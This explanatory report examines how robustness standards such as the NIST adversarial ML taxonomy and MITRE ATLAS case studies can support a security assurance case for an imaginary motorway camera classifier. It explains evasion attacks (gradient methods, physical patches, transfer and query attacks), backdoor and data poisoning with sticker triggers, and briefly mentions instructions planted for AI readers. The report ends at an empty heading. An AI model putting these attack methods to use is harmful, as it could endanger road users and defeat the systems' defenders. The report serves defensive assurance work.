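# Machine-learning robustness standards as a basis for security assurance arguments

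## Assurance arguments and attacks on learned models

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from example data instead of rules written by a programmer. Attackers can make such models fail, and several standards bodies and security agencies have published documents about the problem. ISO and IEC have the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks, and the American non-profit MITRE collects case reports under the name ATLAS. The European standards body ETSI has published a set of documents on securing AI. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has written criteria for auditing AI cloud services, and European committees are drafting standards for Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure.

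An engineer who has to persuade a regulator that a learned component withstands attack usually presents an assurance case. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) describes an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument", backed by evidence, that a system will do what it is meant to do in a stated use and setting. A security case is an assurance case about security. None of the documents above is a security case, and it is unclear how much each would contribute to one.

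### A small assurance case

An imaginary motorway operator has cameras along one stretch of road. A classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a few classes, labels each picture "stopped vehicle" or "clear". If the label is "stopped vehicle", the control system closes the lane. A false alarm therefore closes a lane unnecessarily, while a miss leaves traffic driving at speed towards a stationary car. The supplier trained the classifier on the operator's footage and public images from the internet, using another company's cloud platform.

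Leave attackers aside for a moment. The case begins with a claim, a statement that can be true or false and that needs support. Suppose the operator claims that the system closes the lane for at least 98% of stopped vehicles. Nobody can check that directly before the system goes into service, so the operator splits it into smaller claims about the cameras, the classifier and the lane control, and goes on splitting until a survey or a test report can bear the weight. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language from the University of York in the early 1990s, gives each part of the argument its own shape. With invented numbers, the operator's diagram would contain these elements:

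| Label | Element and shape | Text |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal (rectangle) | The system closes the lane for at least 98% of stopped vehicles |
| C1 | Context (box with rounded ends) | The monitored stretch, in daylight |
| St1 | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument over the steps from camera to lane closure |
| G2 | Goal | The cameras cover every metre of the lane |
| Sn1 | Solution, i.e. evidence (circle) | Site survey of camera coverage |
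| G3 | Goal | The classifier recognises at least 99% of the stopped vehicles in view |
| A1 | Assumption (oval marked A) | The test pictures resemble what the cameras will record in service |
| Sn2 | Solution | Test report: 9,950 of 10,000 stopped vehicles recognised |
| G4 | Undeveloped goal (rectangle with a hollow diamond below) | The control system closes the lane after at least 99% of correct detections |

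Lines with solid arrowheads, which SCSC calls SupportedBy, run down from G1 through St1 to the three lower goals, and from G2 and G3 to their evidence. Lines with hollow arrowheads, called InContextOf, connect C1 to G1 and A1 to G3. An oval marked J holds a justification, the author's reason for choosing a claim or strategy. The hollow diamond under G4 shows that the operator has not yet argued for that goal. GSN can also express reusable argument patterns, and researchers have published some for machine learning.

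Under SCSC's rules, a context or assumption at the side of the diagram applies to the whole argument beneath the element it is attached to, and an assumption is a statement that the author has deliberately left unsupported.

Inferring G1 from the three lower goals takes little more than arithmetic, since 99% of 99% is 98.01%. Inferring G3 from the test report is harder to justify, because ten thousand pictures must represent every vehicle that will ever stop there. The sampling error is small (a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points), so this inference depends almost entirely on A1.

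Sources disagree on how much of this kind of looseness an assurance case may contain. A GSN diagram represents the claim that the supporting goals, if true, are sufficient for the goal above them. *CoDefeater* (2024), a paper on finding objections to assurance cases with language models, describes the arguments as typically inductive, meaning that the sub-claims support the parent claim without making it certain. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter practice, calls for deductive reasoning and accepts inductive steps only where there is no alternative. For a learned component, the stricter standard is hard to meet at the bottom of the argument, where results on some inputs have to support a statement about all of them. The notation cannot help with that step. SCSC states explicitly that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument, and leaves the reader to decide whether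 the evidence is enough.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. For example, a reviewer might notice that all 10,000 test pictures date from June and July. The classifier might fail in low winter sun, which would undermine A1. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets out two ways to resolve such a doubt. The team can refute the defeater, perhaps by testing on winter pictures, and then disregard it. If the evidence sustains the defeater, the team has to change the argument or the system, and a system already in service may have to go offline in the meantime. The operator could narrow C1 to the summer months, which would keep the argument sound but make the system much less useful.

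In GSN, a reviewer draws the objection as a goal or a solution, links it to its target with a dashed Challenges arrow, and puts a cross over whatever the objection defeats. SCSC warns against challenging the wrong target. If the July test report is accurate, for example, the fault lies in the inference from the report to G3. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a fixed format for recording defeaters, includes a field for the reasoning behind each one, so that reviewers can audit it when the team dismisses an objection. One of the reasons it lists is a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the claim. Attacks on learned models produce this mismatch, and adding more pictures of ordinary traffic will not fix it.

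### Evasion and poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, describes attacks on models both during training and after deployment. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a trained model's input to make the model err. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data or a pre-trained model so that the resulting model misbehaves. A model is adversarially robust to the extent that its outputs stay correct when an attacker chooses how to alter its inputs.

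An attacker on the motorway might fix a printed sheet to the back of a lorry and stop in a live lane, causing the classifier to label the scene "clear". Eykholt and colleagues did something similar with road signs, evading a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. Physical attacks are harder than changes to an image file because the pattern has to work at different distances and angles, in different lighting, and within the limits of the camera. A pattern that only works from one spot at noon would be a small threat to the operator. However, Vassilev and colleagues describe physical attacks designed to survive such distortions, including one against object detectors, which are harder to fool than plain image classifiers.

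An attacker can poison the classifier through the public images used to train it. The attacker uploads photographs of stopped vehicles, each with a small yellow sticker, and labels the road in them as clear. The supplier downloads these photographs with the rest of the training data, and the classifier learns to associate the sticker with an empty road. Months later, a car with a yellow sticker stops in the lane and the lane stays open. This kind of poisoning is called a backdoor, and the sticker is its trigger. Gu and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2017 with a small patch on images. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which an adversary with limited funds could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training.

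The backdoor would barely change the operator's test report. Poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, but no vehicle in the operator's test set has the sticker, so the classifier could still score 9,950 out of 10,000. The attacker has to succeed both in the training data and on the road, which gives the operator two places to intervene.

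### Searching for failures

Rain, dirt on the lens and faulty sensors also change a classifier's input, and engineers have long known how to argue about them by estimating how often each disturbance occurs and how often the system fails under it. Write f for the classifier, x for a picture, y for its correct label and δ for a change to the picture. Against random disturbance, the operator wants the probability that f(x + δ) differs from y to be small. An attacker needs only one δ that works, so the claim about attacks is that *no* change up to a size ε, the perturbation budget, makes f(x + δ) differ from y. A classifier that fails on one allowed change in a billion could pass every feasible random test and still give no protection against an attacker who can find such a change.

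A small change that makes a classifier fail is often easy to find, and a toy calculation shows why. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a stopped vehicle if the sum is high enough. The weights all have the same size w, but some are positive and some negative. Noise that randomly moves each pixel up or down by ε typically shifts the sum by about εw√n, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can move each pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the sum, which shifts it by εwn. This shift is √n times larger, or 1,000 times larger for a picture with a million pixels. Neural networks are not linear, but the Fast Gradient Sign Method of Goodfellow and colleagues works in much the same way. In place of the weights, it uses the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the model's error.

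The attacker also does not need access to the model's internals. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who cannot query the operator's classifier can train a substitute, perhaps on the same public images, and craft the pattern against that, because patterns that fool one model often fool another.

This undermines some standard arguments in safety engineering. If two cameras each independently miss 1% of stopped vehicles, the operator can claim that both will miss the same vehicle only once in 10,000 cases. That calculation doesn't hold for a printed sheet that works from both angles, because a single cause defeats both cameras. Evidence about attacks also goes out of date because researchers keep improving them, whereas fog in 2030 will be much like fog today. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that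 looked sound against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. An argument about attacks therefore needs an attacker model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, where an argument about weather would use a frequency table.

Real attackers may rely less on mathematics than this suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work the NIST taxonomy also covers, examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 adversarial examples, in which the attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation. Trial and error is still a way to search for inputs that evade a detector. However, a guarantee about tiny pixel changes would not cover a cropped logo.

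*Assurance 2.0* requires evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation. The operator's test report does so for G3 in ordinary traffic, since a poor classifier would have scored worse. But the report provides almost no evidence that the classifier withstands evasion, because a fragile classifier could have produced the same 9,950. A fragile one might even have scored slightly higher, since training a model to resist attacks usually reduces its accuracy on clean data.

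### Kinds of document and their force

If ordinary test reports cannot support the argument, the operator will turn to published documents, which differ considerably in status. A taxonomy classifies and names attacks. NIST's taxonomy is voluntary and creates no legal standard. A technical report contains explanatory material, according to ETSI's *Understanding standards*, and the European standards body CEN also issues its technical reports for information. Technical specifications, by contrast, contain requirements. ETSI uses them when it wants a document available quickly, and CEN uses them when the state of the art is not yet stable enough for a European Standard.

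Companies may ignore an international standard, such as ISO/IEC 24029-2 on mathematical proof, unless a law or contract requires them to follow it. A European Standard (EN) imposes stronger obligations, but mainly on the national standards bodies. For example, ETSI adopted its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) on 8 December 2025, and the national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. A supplier does not break the law merely by not reading the standard.

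A harmonised standard is a European Standard that the European Commission has requested and whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. Products that comply with it are presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. EU-OSHA's *European standards* explains that using the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer who takes another route must prove that the product meets those requirements. An audit catalogue, such as the German BSI's, is a list of criteria that an independent auditor uses to examine a provider.

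A document's legal force is a poor guide to its value as evidence. Complying with a harmonised standard could settle a manufacturer's legal position without producing any measurements of the classifier, and a taxonomy with no legal force might contain the best available list of attacks to test.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement that users have to meet to conform, and "should" marks a recommendation that they may decline and still conform. ETSI bans the word "must" from its own documents except in direct quotations. Normative text contains what conformity depends on, and informative text explains or advises. All 25 references in ETSI's baseline standard are informative, including an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy, MITRE's list of mitigations and ETSI's own specification for assessing conformity, so a developer could conform without reading any of them. In SCSC's standard, the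 definition of GSN is normative and the guidance on arguing well is informative, so a diagram can follow every rule of the notation and still present a poor argument.

How an operator can use any of these documents depends on which claim it supports, what evidence it produces or requires, and what it omits. A document may support the claim that the supplier followed a procedure without supporting the claim that the classifier recognises a lorry with a printed sheet on it. Some documents describe a method that produces a proof or a measurement, while others require somebody to keep records. Each omission leaves a goal with a hollow diamond beneath it, which the operator must develop from another source or leave open. Vassilev and colleagues, for instance, make no recommendation on how much risk is tolerable, because they regard that as specific to each application. An operator who learns that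 a printed sheet fools the classifier one time in twenty will have to look elsewhere to find out whether that rate is acceptable.

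## Surveys of known attacks: NIST AI 100-2

An argument that the motorway classifier withstands attack has to start from a list of attacks, and NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, is an obvious source. Vassilev and colleagues compiled the March 2025 edition from a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. The taxonomy can help the operator decide which attacks the argument must cover, but it contains no evidence about any particular classifier.

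The taxonomy is divided into predictive AI, which covers models that assign a label or estimate a number, and generative AI, which covers models that produce text, images or other content. The motorway classifier is predictive AI. If the supplier replaced it with a large model that takes images as input and follows written instructions, much of the generative AI half would apply too, and the sheet on the lorry might simply carry an instruction to report a clear road.

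### Stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge

Within each half, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A predictive model has two stages, training and deployment. The attacker may want an availability breakdown, which denies other people timely and reliable use of the system; an integrity violation, which makes the model give the answers the attacker wants; or a privacy compromise, which leaks information about the training data or the model. Making the model miss a lorry is an integrity violation, while setting off so many false alarms that the operator switches the system off causes an availability breakdown.

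NIST AI 100-2 lists six capabilities that attackers of predictive models may have. Training data control lets them insert or modify some of the training examples, and testing data control lets them change the inputs that the deployed model receives. Model control lets them change the model's parameters, and source code control lets them change the learning algorithm or the libraries it uses. Query access lets them submit inputs and see the outputs. The sixth, label limit, is really a restriction, because the attacker can alter training examples but cannot choose their labels.

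A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and any defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to query it. A grey-box attacker knows something in between, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Black-box attacks are the most practical, while white-box analysis tests a system against the worst case. Attackers can also learn more about a system during an attack. In model extraction, an attacker uses queries to build a model that performs much like the original, then uses what they learn from the copy to attack the original.

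### Evasion classes

The first class of evasion attack requires white-box access. The attacker treats the attack as an optimisation problem, looking for a small change δ that makes f(x + δ) differ from y. The Fast Gradient Sign Method takes a single step. Projected Gradient Descent takes many, repeating

x′ ← P(x′ + α · sign(∇L)),

where L is the model's error on the altered picture x′, α is the step size, and P moves the picture back inside the perturbation budget whenever a step leaves it. The budget depends on how the attacker measures distance. The ℓ₀ distance counts the altered pixels, ℓ₂ is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. A guarantee for one of these distances does not automatically carry over to another at a useful size.

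Some white-box attacks produce a universal perturbation, one pattern that causes errors on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built such patterns from a sample of images and found that they also worked on networks with other architectures. A universal perturbation would be worse for the operator than an attack on one picture, since drivers could share a single design. Expectation over transformation, a technique for physical attacks such as the printed sheet, optimises the pattern over many viewpoints at once.

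Query-based black-box evasion depends on what the model returns. If it returns confidence scores, the attacker can make small changes to the input and estimate the gradient from how the score changes. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image the model already misclassifies and move it in random steps towards the original image, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. Attacks transferred from a substitute model can work without queries, and their success depends partly on the target's vulnerability and the substitute's complexity.

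### Poisoning classes

Poisoning attacks differ more in the access they require, as the following classes show.

| Class | What the attacker does | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Degrades the model on all inputs, for example by flipping labels | Training data, and often a large share of it |
| Clean-label poisoning | Alters training examples that somebody else labels | Training data, without the labels |
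| Targeted poisoning | Changes the prediction for a few chosen inputs | Training data, usually without the labels |
| Backdoor poisoning | Teaches the model to link a trigger with a label | Training data and inputs in service, or source code |
| Clean-label backdoor | Does the same without changing any label | As for a backdoor, but typically with more poisoned examples |
| Model poisoning | Changes the model's parameters directly | The model itself, for example as its supplier |

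Targeted poisoning does not require the attacker to place a trigger on the road. To make a network miss one particular lorry, an attacker might upload pictures of empty roads, altered so that the network's internal representation of them resembles that of the lorry. Jagielski and colleagues extended the idea to whole subpopulations, such as all white vans. Their attack requires little knowledge of the model, and the number of poisoned examples it needs grows with the size of the subpopulation.

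Triggers don't have to look like the yellow sticker either. Researchers have used sunglasses, earrings and natural-looking reflections. An attacker with access to the training environment can also put the backdoor in the network's structure, which Vassilev and colleagues say could happen in cloud services. In a related supply-chain attack, the attacker manipulates the random numbers used in training so that the model performs badly on chosen classes. The motorway supplier trains on another company's platform, so both attacks are plausible enough to consider.

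### An attacker model for the motorway

The operator can now write an attacker model and attach it to a new goal, G5. All the numbers in the version below are invented.

| Label | Category | Text in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| G5 | (undeveloped goal) | The classifier recognises enough stopped vehicles when this attacker is present |
| C2 | Goal | The attacker wants the classifier to label a stopped vehicle "clear" |
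| C3 | Knowledge | The attacker knows the model, its training data and its defences |
| C4 | Testing data control | The attacker can put printed objects of up to one square metre in the scene |
| A2 | Testing data control | The attacker cannot alter pictures between the camera and the classifier |
| A3 | Training data control | The attacker controls at most 0.1% of the public images, and none of the operator's footage |
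| A4 | Model and source code control | Nobody at the supplier, the cloud company or the library developers tampers with the model |

The contexts define what G5 means. A reviewer may object that C2 is too narrow because it ignores false alarms, but C2, unlike A2, cannot turn out to be false. If an intruder gets into the camera network, A2 is false and everything below G5 no longer has a valid basis.

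The choice of attacker knowledge shows why this distinction matters. Under C3 the attacker already has full knowledge of the system, so a leak of the model would not weaken the argument. If the operator chose a black-box attacker instead, it would have to assume that the model stays secret and that nobody can build a good substitute. It would also have to account for query access, because anyone who stops in a motorway lane can see whether the lane closes. Collecting a thousand labels this way would be slow and dangerous, but possible. Assuming white-box knowledge avoids these assumptions but makes G5 much harder to support.

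The supplier can also change the attacker model by changing its own procedures. At present it downloads the labels along with the public images. If its staff labelled every image themselves, the label limit would apply, and the attacker would have to use clean-label methods. A4 is harder to deal with, because Vassilev and colleagues call resistance to supply-chain model poisoning a critical open problem. The operator would have to support A4 with evidence about the companies involved or state that it is an unsupported assumption. The attacker model does not include the effort each capability requires, which attack-potential ratings cover.

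### Limits of the known defences

Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work, and researchers have begun to prove limits on what common defences can achieve.

Three defences against evasion have held up so far. In adversarial training, the developer generates attacks during training and adds them to the data with their correct labels, which takes a lot of computing time. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. It gives a provable guarantee, but typically only for some inputs and only for small ℓ₂ changes. Formal verification proves properties of the network directly but scales poorly.

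All three involve a trade-off between robustness and accuracy that the operator can quantify. G3 requires the classifier to recognise 99% of stopped vehicles in ordinary traffic, and according to the test report, it recognised 99.5%. Adversarial training can therefore lower this rate by at most half a percentage point before the original safety argument fails. After this retraining, the supplier would have to repeat the ordinary test, because the old report covers a different model.

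It is also hard to tell whether a defence works. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 defences with adaptive attacks, which they designed for each defence. Some of the failed defences had only masked the gradient. This stops attacks that follow the gradient, so the defence tests well, but the model is as fragile as before, and an attacker can still succeed by substituting an approximate gradient. A report that standard attacks failed is therefore weak evidence for G5 unless the testers also designed attacks for that defence.

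Defences against poisoning also have gaps. Filtering the training data works best when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large fraction of it. Methods that reconstruct a backdoor's trigger generally assume that the trigger is at a fixed location in the picture, but the yellow sticker could be anywhere on a car. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. A classifier learns that a sticker indicates an empty road just as it learns that hazard lights indicate a stopped car.

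Certified defences do better in theory. In one approach, the developer divides the training data into separate subsets, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote, so each poisoned picture can corrupt only one vote. If 900 of 1,000 models vote "stopped vehicle" and 100 vote "clear", the attacker needs at least 400 poisoned pictures to produce even a tie. But each model is trained on only a thousandth of the data, so accuracy is likely to suffer. The attacker may also have more than 400 pictures, because A3 allows the attacker 0.1% of the public images, which is 1,000 pictures if the supplier downloads a million.

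### Editions and revisions

The previous edition came out in January 2024, although its document number ends in "e2023". In a presentation on the differences, Vassilev listed a new index of attacks, revised classes of attack on generative models, and additions on agents, supply chains and benchmark datasets. Staff from the American and British AI safety institutes also joined as authors. Most of the changes concern generative AI, and the index is the useful one for the motorway operator. It gives each class of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning, so a reviewer can look up exactly what an assurance case refers to. The operator should record the edition along with the identifier. Since June 2025, the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index begins.

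In 2025 NIST planned to update the taxonomy every year, but the next version took nearly 20 months. Vassilev and colleagues released it on 9 November 2026 as an initial public draft, numbered SP 2400-102, with comments due by 18 December. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which can take actions as well as produce answers, and has a separate index for them. The draft uses "SI" throughout because an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The March 2025 edition is still the latest final version.

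### The argument from a complete list

The taxonomy cannot support the goal "All evasion and poisoning threats to the classifier have been identified", even if the operator works through every evasion and poisoning class in the index and writes down how each would apply to the motorway.

Vassilev and colleagues say that their survey is not exhaustive. They aimed to cover the most widely studied and currently effective attacks, in a field that had produced more than 11,000 papers since 2021. An effective attack that few people have studied could easily be missing. They also leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. For example, an intruder who replaced the camera feed with a recording of an empty road would defeat the motorway system without using any method in the taxonomy.

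The history of the field suggests that such an argument would become outdated as new attacks appear. An operator who reviewed the published attacks in 2016 would have found evasion and several kinds of poisoning, but no backdoors, which appeared a year later. The operator's record would have covered all the published attacks and still missed the yellow sticker. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. In an assurance case, that would mean setting a date to review the list of threats.

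The classification of attacker knowledge is close to complete because it ranges from nothing to everything. An argument that holds against a white-box attacker therefore also holds against a less informed one with the same capabilities. This follows from logic rather than from the survey. Attacker capabilities have no such upper limit, and the six in the taxonomy are those that researchers have used so far.

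The taxonomy also does not show which attacks are likely, because researchers choose attacks that are interesting or publishable, while attackers choose them for gain. NIST AI 100-2 describes poisoning as difficult to mount in the real world, yet gives it slightly more pages than evasion. Case reports such as MITRE's are more direct evidence of what attackers do. The mitigations listed for each attack class do not establish an adequate defence either, because many have failed.

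The operator can defend a more modest goal: "The operator has considered every evasion and poisoning class in the March 2025 edition and recorded why each does or does not apply." The written record is direct evidence for this, and a reviewer can check it line by line. This is useful because a team relying on its own ideas might have thought of the printed sheet but not the public images.

### NIST's control overlays

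NIST is also using the taxonomy to select security controls. Its SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of controls, such as access restrictions and event logging. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with supplementary guidance, tailored from a standard baseline. The overlay project covers predictive AI, generative AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers.

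Progress has been slow. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. NIST (2026) moved the first drafts to the third quarter of that fiscal year (April to June 2026) in an annotated outline for a January 2026 workshop, and planned to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the newest text on predictive systems.

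The outline's method is to match the attacks in the taxonomy with controls, note which controls the organisation should already have, and tailor them to each use case. NIST assumes a system of moderate impact, which may be too low for one whose failure could kill someone. Of the 11 sample controls, four have the identifier for evasion: impact analysis, threat modelling, quality metrics and the reuse of threat information. None has the identifier for backdoors. The control for real-time monitoring covers poisoning and evasion, but its only identifier is for model extraction. These may be accidents of an early draft, since the list is explicitly incomplete and the proposed additions include provenance checks.

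Even a finished overlay would mainly support claims about how the supplier and operator run the system. The control on quality metrics comes closest to supporting G5, because under it an organisation should not deploy a model that misses its metrics for resilience against known attacks, but NIST leaves the organisation to define those metrics.

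## Case reports: MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is a public collection of attack methods and case reports. NIST's taxonomy covers the attacks that researchers have studied, and the motorway operator can use ATLAS to find out which of them someone has carried out against a working system. None of its case studies concerns road traffic, so the operator has to argue from cases in other fields, such as fraud and malware.

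### Contents and submissions

ATLAS follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. Its tactics are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as reconnaissance, initial access and impact, and its techniques are ways of achieving them. The printed sheet on the lorry falls under a sub-technique that MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures* defines to include stickers, disguises, decoys and lights aimed at a sensor. A case study breaks one attack into steps and assigns each step a tactic and a technique. MITRE links each mitigation, or countermeasure, to the techniques it might help against.

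The July 2026 release of ATLAS (2026.07) contains 16 tactics, 37 mitigations and 68 case studies (MITRE, 2026). *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a copy of the May release, lists 101 techniques. The training company EC-Council counts 170, probably because it includes sub-techniques. At its launch in June 2021, ATLAS listed 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). MITRE now publishes a release every month, so an assurance case that cites ATLAS should give the release number.

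Most of the recent additions to ATLAS concern language models and agents. The spring 2025 release added 19 techniques, including ways of planting false documents where a chatbot will retrieve them, according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists another 15 techniques and sub-techniques for September 2025, which MITRE developed with the security company Zenity. Most of them concern agents. MITRE's *OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) is a rapid study of incidents involving an AI assistant that can act on its user's systems. Of the 23 case studies added between January and July 2026, all but two concern language models or agents, so the older entries are more useful for an image classifier.

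People outside MITRE can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies for ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe new workflows for this and name 16 contributing organisations, mostly banks and technology or security companies. When someone uploads a case study, the website checks the file against a schema, which describes the fields it should contain (MITRE, *ATLAS Data*). This check can catch a missing date, but it can't establish that the attack happened. Published entries name the actor and the target, and many cite references, but they have no field for how anyone verified the attack.

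Contributors may also have a commercial interest in the cases they submit. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports that MITRE accepted a scenario from the internal red team at iProov, a company that sells face verification. A red team attacks systems to test them. iProov presented the acceptance as recognition that the threat is real. MITRE labels the case an exercise, and the entry cites no references.

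### Evasion: a fraud on a tax office

The ATLAS entry on the Shanghai tax office describes a real incident. From 2018, two people used other people's identities to get past the office's facial recognition service, then sent invoices from a fake company and collected $77 million. MITRE divides the attack into eight steps:

| Step | Tactic | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Bought identity details and high-definition face photographs on an online black market |
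| 2 | Resource Development | Registered accounts in the tax system under those identities |
| 3 | Resource Development | Bought customised low-end mobile phones |
| 4 | Resource Development | Obtained modified Android software and a virtual camera app |
| 5 | Resource Development | Obtained software that turns a still photograph into a video of a blinking face |
| 6 | AI Model Access | Fed the video to the recognition service through the virtual camera |
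| 7 | Initial Access | Passed the face check and entered the tax system as the victim |
| 8 | Impact | Sent the fraudulent invoices |

The attackers replaced the camera's output, so they never had to hold anything up to a lens. The motorway operator's assumption A2 rules out such a replacement. MITRE still classifies the seventh step as "Evade AI Model", so that technique covers much more than the optimised perturbations in NIST's taxonomy.

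The case does not transfer directly to the motorway, because the fraudsters controlled the phones that supplied the pictures, whereas the operator's roadside cameras send pictures over its own network. A reviewer could still reasonably cite the fraud as a reason to doubt A2, and the operator could answer with evidence that the control system authenticates each camera's feed.

The entry lists a security team at the Chinese company Ant Group as its reporter and cites one newspaper article. It does not give the number of failed attempts, so readers cannot tell from it how hard the service was to fool.

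### Poisoning: mutant ransomware

MITRE also labels its VirusTotal case an incident. People upload suspicious files to VirusTotal, and security companies use the files to improve their detectors. An unknown person used metame, a program that rewrites the code of other programs, to turn a sample of a common ransomware family into many variants, and then uploaded them. Several security vendors began to classify the variants as that family, although most of the variants would not run. The variants thus entered the data that models use to recognise the ransomware.

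Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of the family. They found that the samples' code was 74% to 98% similar and that every file had the same compile time.

This case resembles what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, since the vendors chose the labels. It supports the claim that a stranger can get bad samples into shared training data. The evidence for any further harm is weaker because the entry cites no references and does not identify a model trained on the variants or report a measured loss of accuracy. The attacker is unknown, so the motive is also a guess.

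One ATLAS exercise is closer to the motorway supplier's situation. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents separately. Researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other organisations found that some addresses belonged to expired domains, which an attacker could buy and fill with new material. For 10 popular datasets, enough domains were for sale to carry out a poisoning attack. If the supplier uses such a list, it may train on different pictures from those the compilers saw. Supporting the operator's 0.1% limit in A3 would then require evidence about who owns the domains.

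### Inference from a single case

A well-documented case can refute the claim that an attack is impossible, or that no criminal would bother with it. The *Case Studies Page* in ATLAS's predecessor used its cases this way. It said that attacks on machine learning had historically taken place in controlled academic settings, and offered the cases as evidence of attacks in the wild.

The value of a case study depends partly on whether it describes an incident or an exercise. In the July 2026 release, 18 of the 68 case studies are incidents and 50 are exercises, but EC-Council calls them "real-world" without distinguishing the two. An incident shows that somebody had a reason to attack, which an exercise cannot show, though exercises often include better measurements. For example, researchers at Palo Alto Networks attacked a public model for detecting the web domains that malware generates to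 contact its controllers. The model had detected more than 70% of the domains from each of 16 malware families. After the researchers inserted a single string into each domain name, the detection rate fell below 25% for every family.

MITRE's labels need careful reading because some entries it classes as incidents include hypothetical steps. In one, researchers discovered that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had left its source code open to strangers, and the last step describes only what an attacker could have done next. Another covers a deepfake tool on sale to criminals, and its steps describe how a buyer could use it.

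Seven of the 18 incidents involve evasion or poisoning, on a fairly generous reading. The five evasion cases are the tax fraud, the deepfake tool, a man who wore wigs to pass identity checks in California, altered logos on phishing pages, and malware containing instructions meant to mislead an AI detector. The two poisoning cases are VirusTotal and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse within a day of its launch in 2016. Most of the other incidents involve stolen credentials, malicious software packages and similar problems, which are more relevant to A4 than to G5.

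The phishing case comes from work by Apruzzese and colleagues. MITRE records that the altered logos fooled the model that looks for imitated brands, but the detector's other components still flagged the pages. Similarly, a motorway system that uses radar as well as cameras might still work correctly when a printed sheet fools the camera classifier. Evidence that an attack fools the classifier therefore counts against G5 but does not show whether the lane closes.

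Since September 2025 each technique has also had a maturity grade. MITRE uses "Feasible" for a technique that has worked in research, "Demonstrated" for one that has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" for one that an attacker has used in a real incident. The grade applies to the technique across all systems, so a technique could be graded "Realized" because of face-recognition fraud even if no one had tried it on a roadside camera.

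### Why ATLAS gives no attack rates

The operator cannot use ATLAS to estimate how often attackers target systems like the motorway's, because it contains neither a count of attacks nor a count of the systems exposed to them. Reporting is voluntary, and a company that has lost money to an attack may prefer not to disclose it. Victims also cannot report attacks they have not noticed. For example, if the yellow sticker hid a stopped car, the operator's staff would probably record an ordinary missed detection.

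The absence of road-traffic cases from ATLAS is weak evidence of safety. Suppose attackers had struck roadside cameras 100 times, and each attack independently had a 1% chance of being recorded in ATLAS. The chance of finding no entry would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. The operator has no good estimate of that 1%, and a lower figure would make an empty record even less informative.

Trends in the collection are no more reliable. It had 22 of its present case studies by the end of 2024, then gained 23 in 2025 and 23 more by the end of July 2026. Attacks may well have become more common, but more effort by the compilers would produce the same rise. MITRE's Secure AI project, which began in 2024, helped to develop or update more than 20 case studies, according to Cunningham and Dotter. Incidents make up 18 of the 68 entries, but the operator cannot conclude that 26% of attacks are real, because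 that fraction depends on what researchers chose to try and what contributors chose to submit.

### Mitigations

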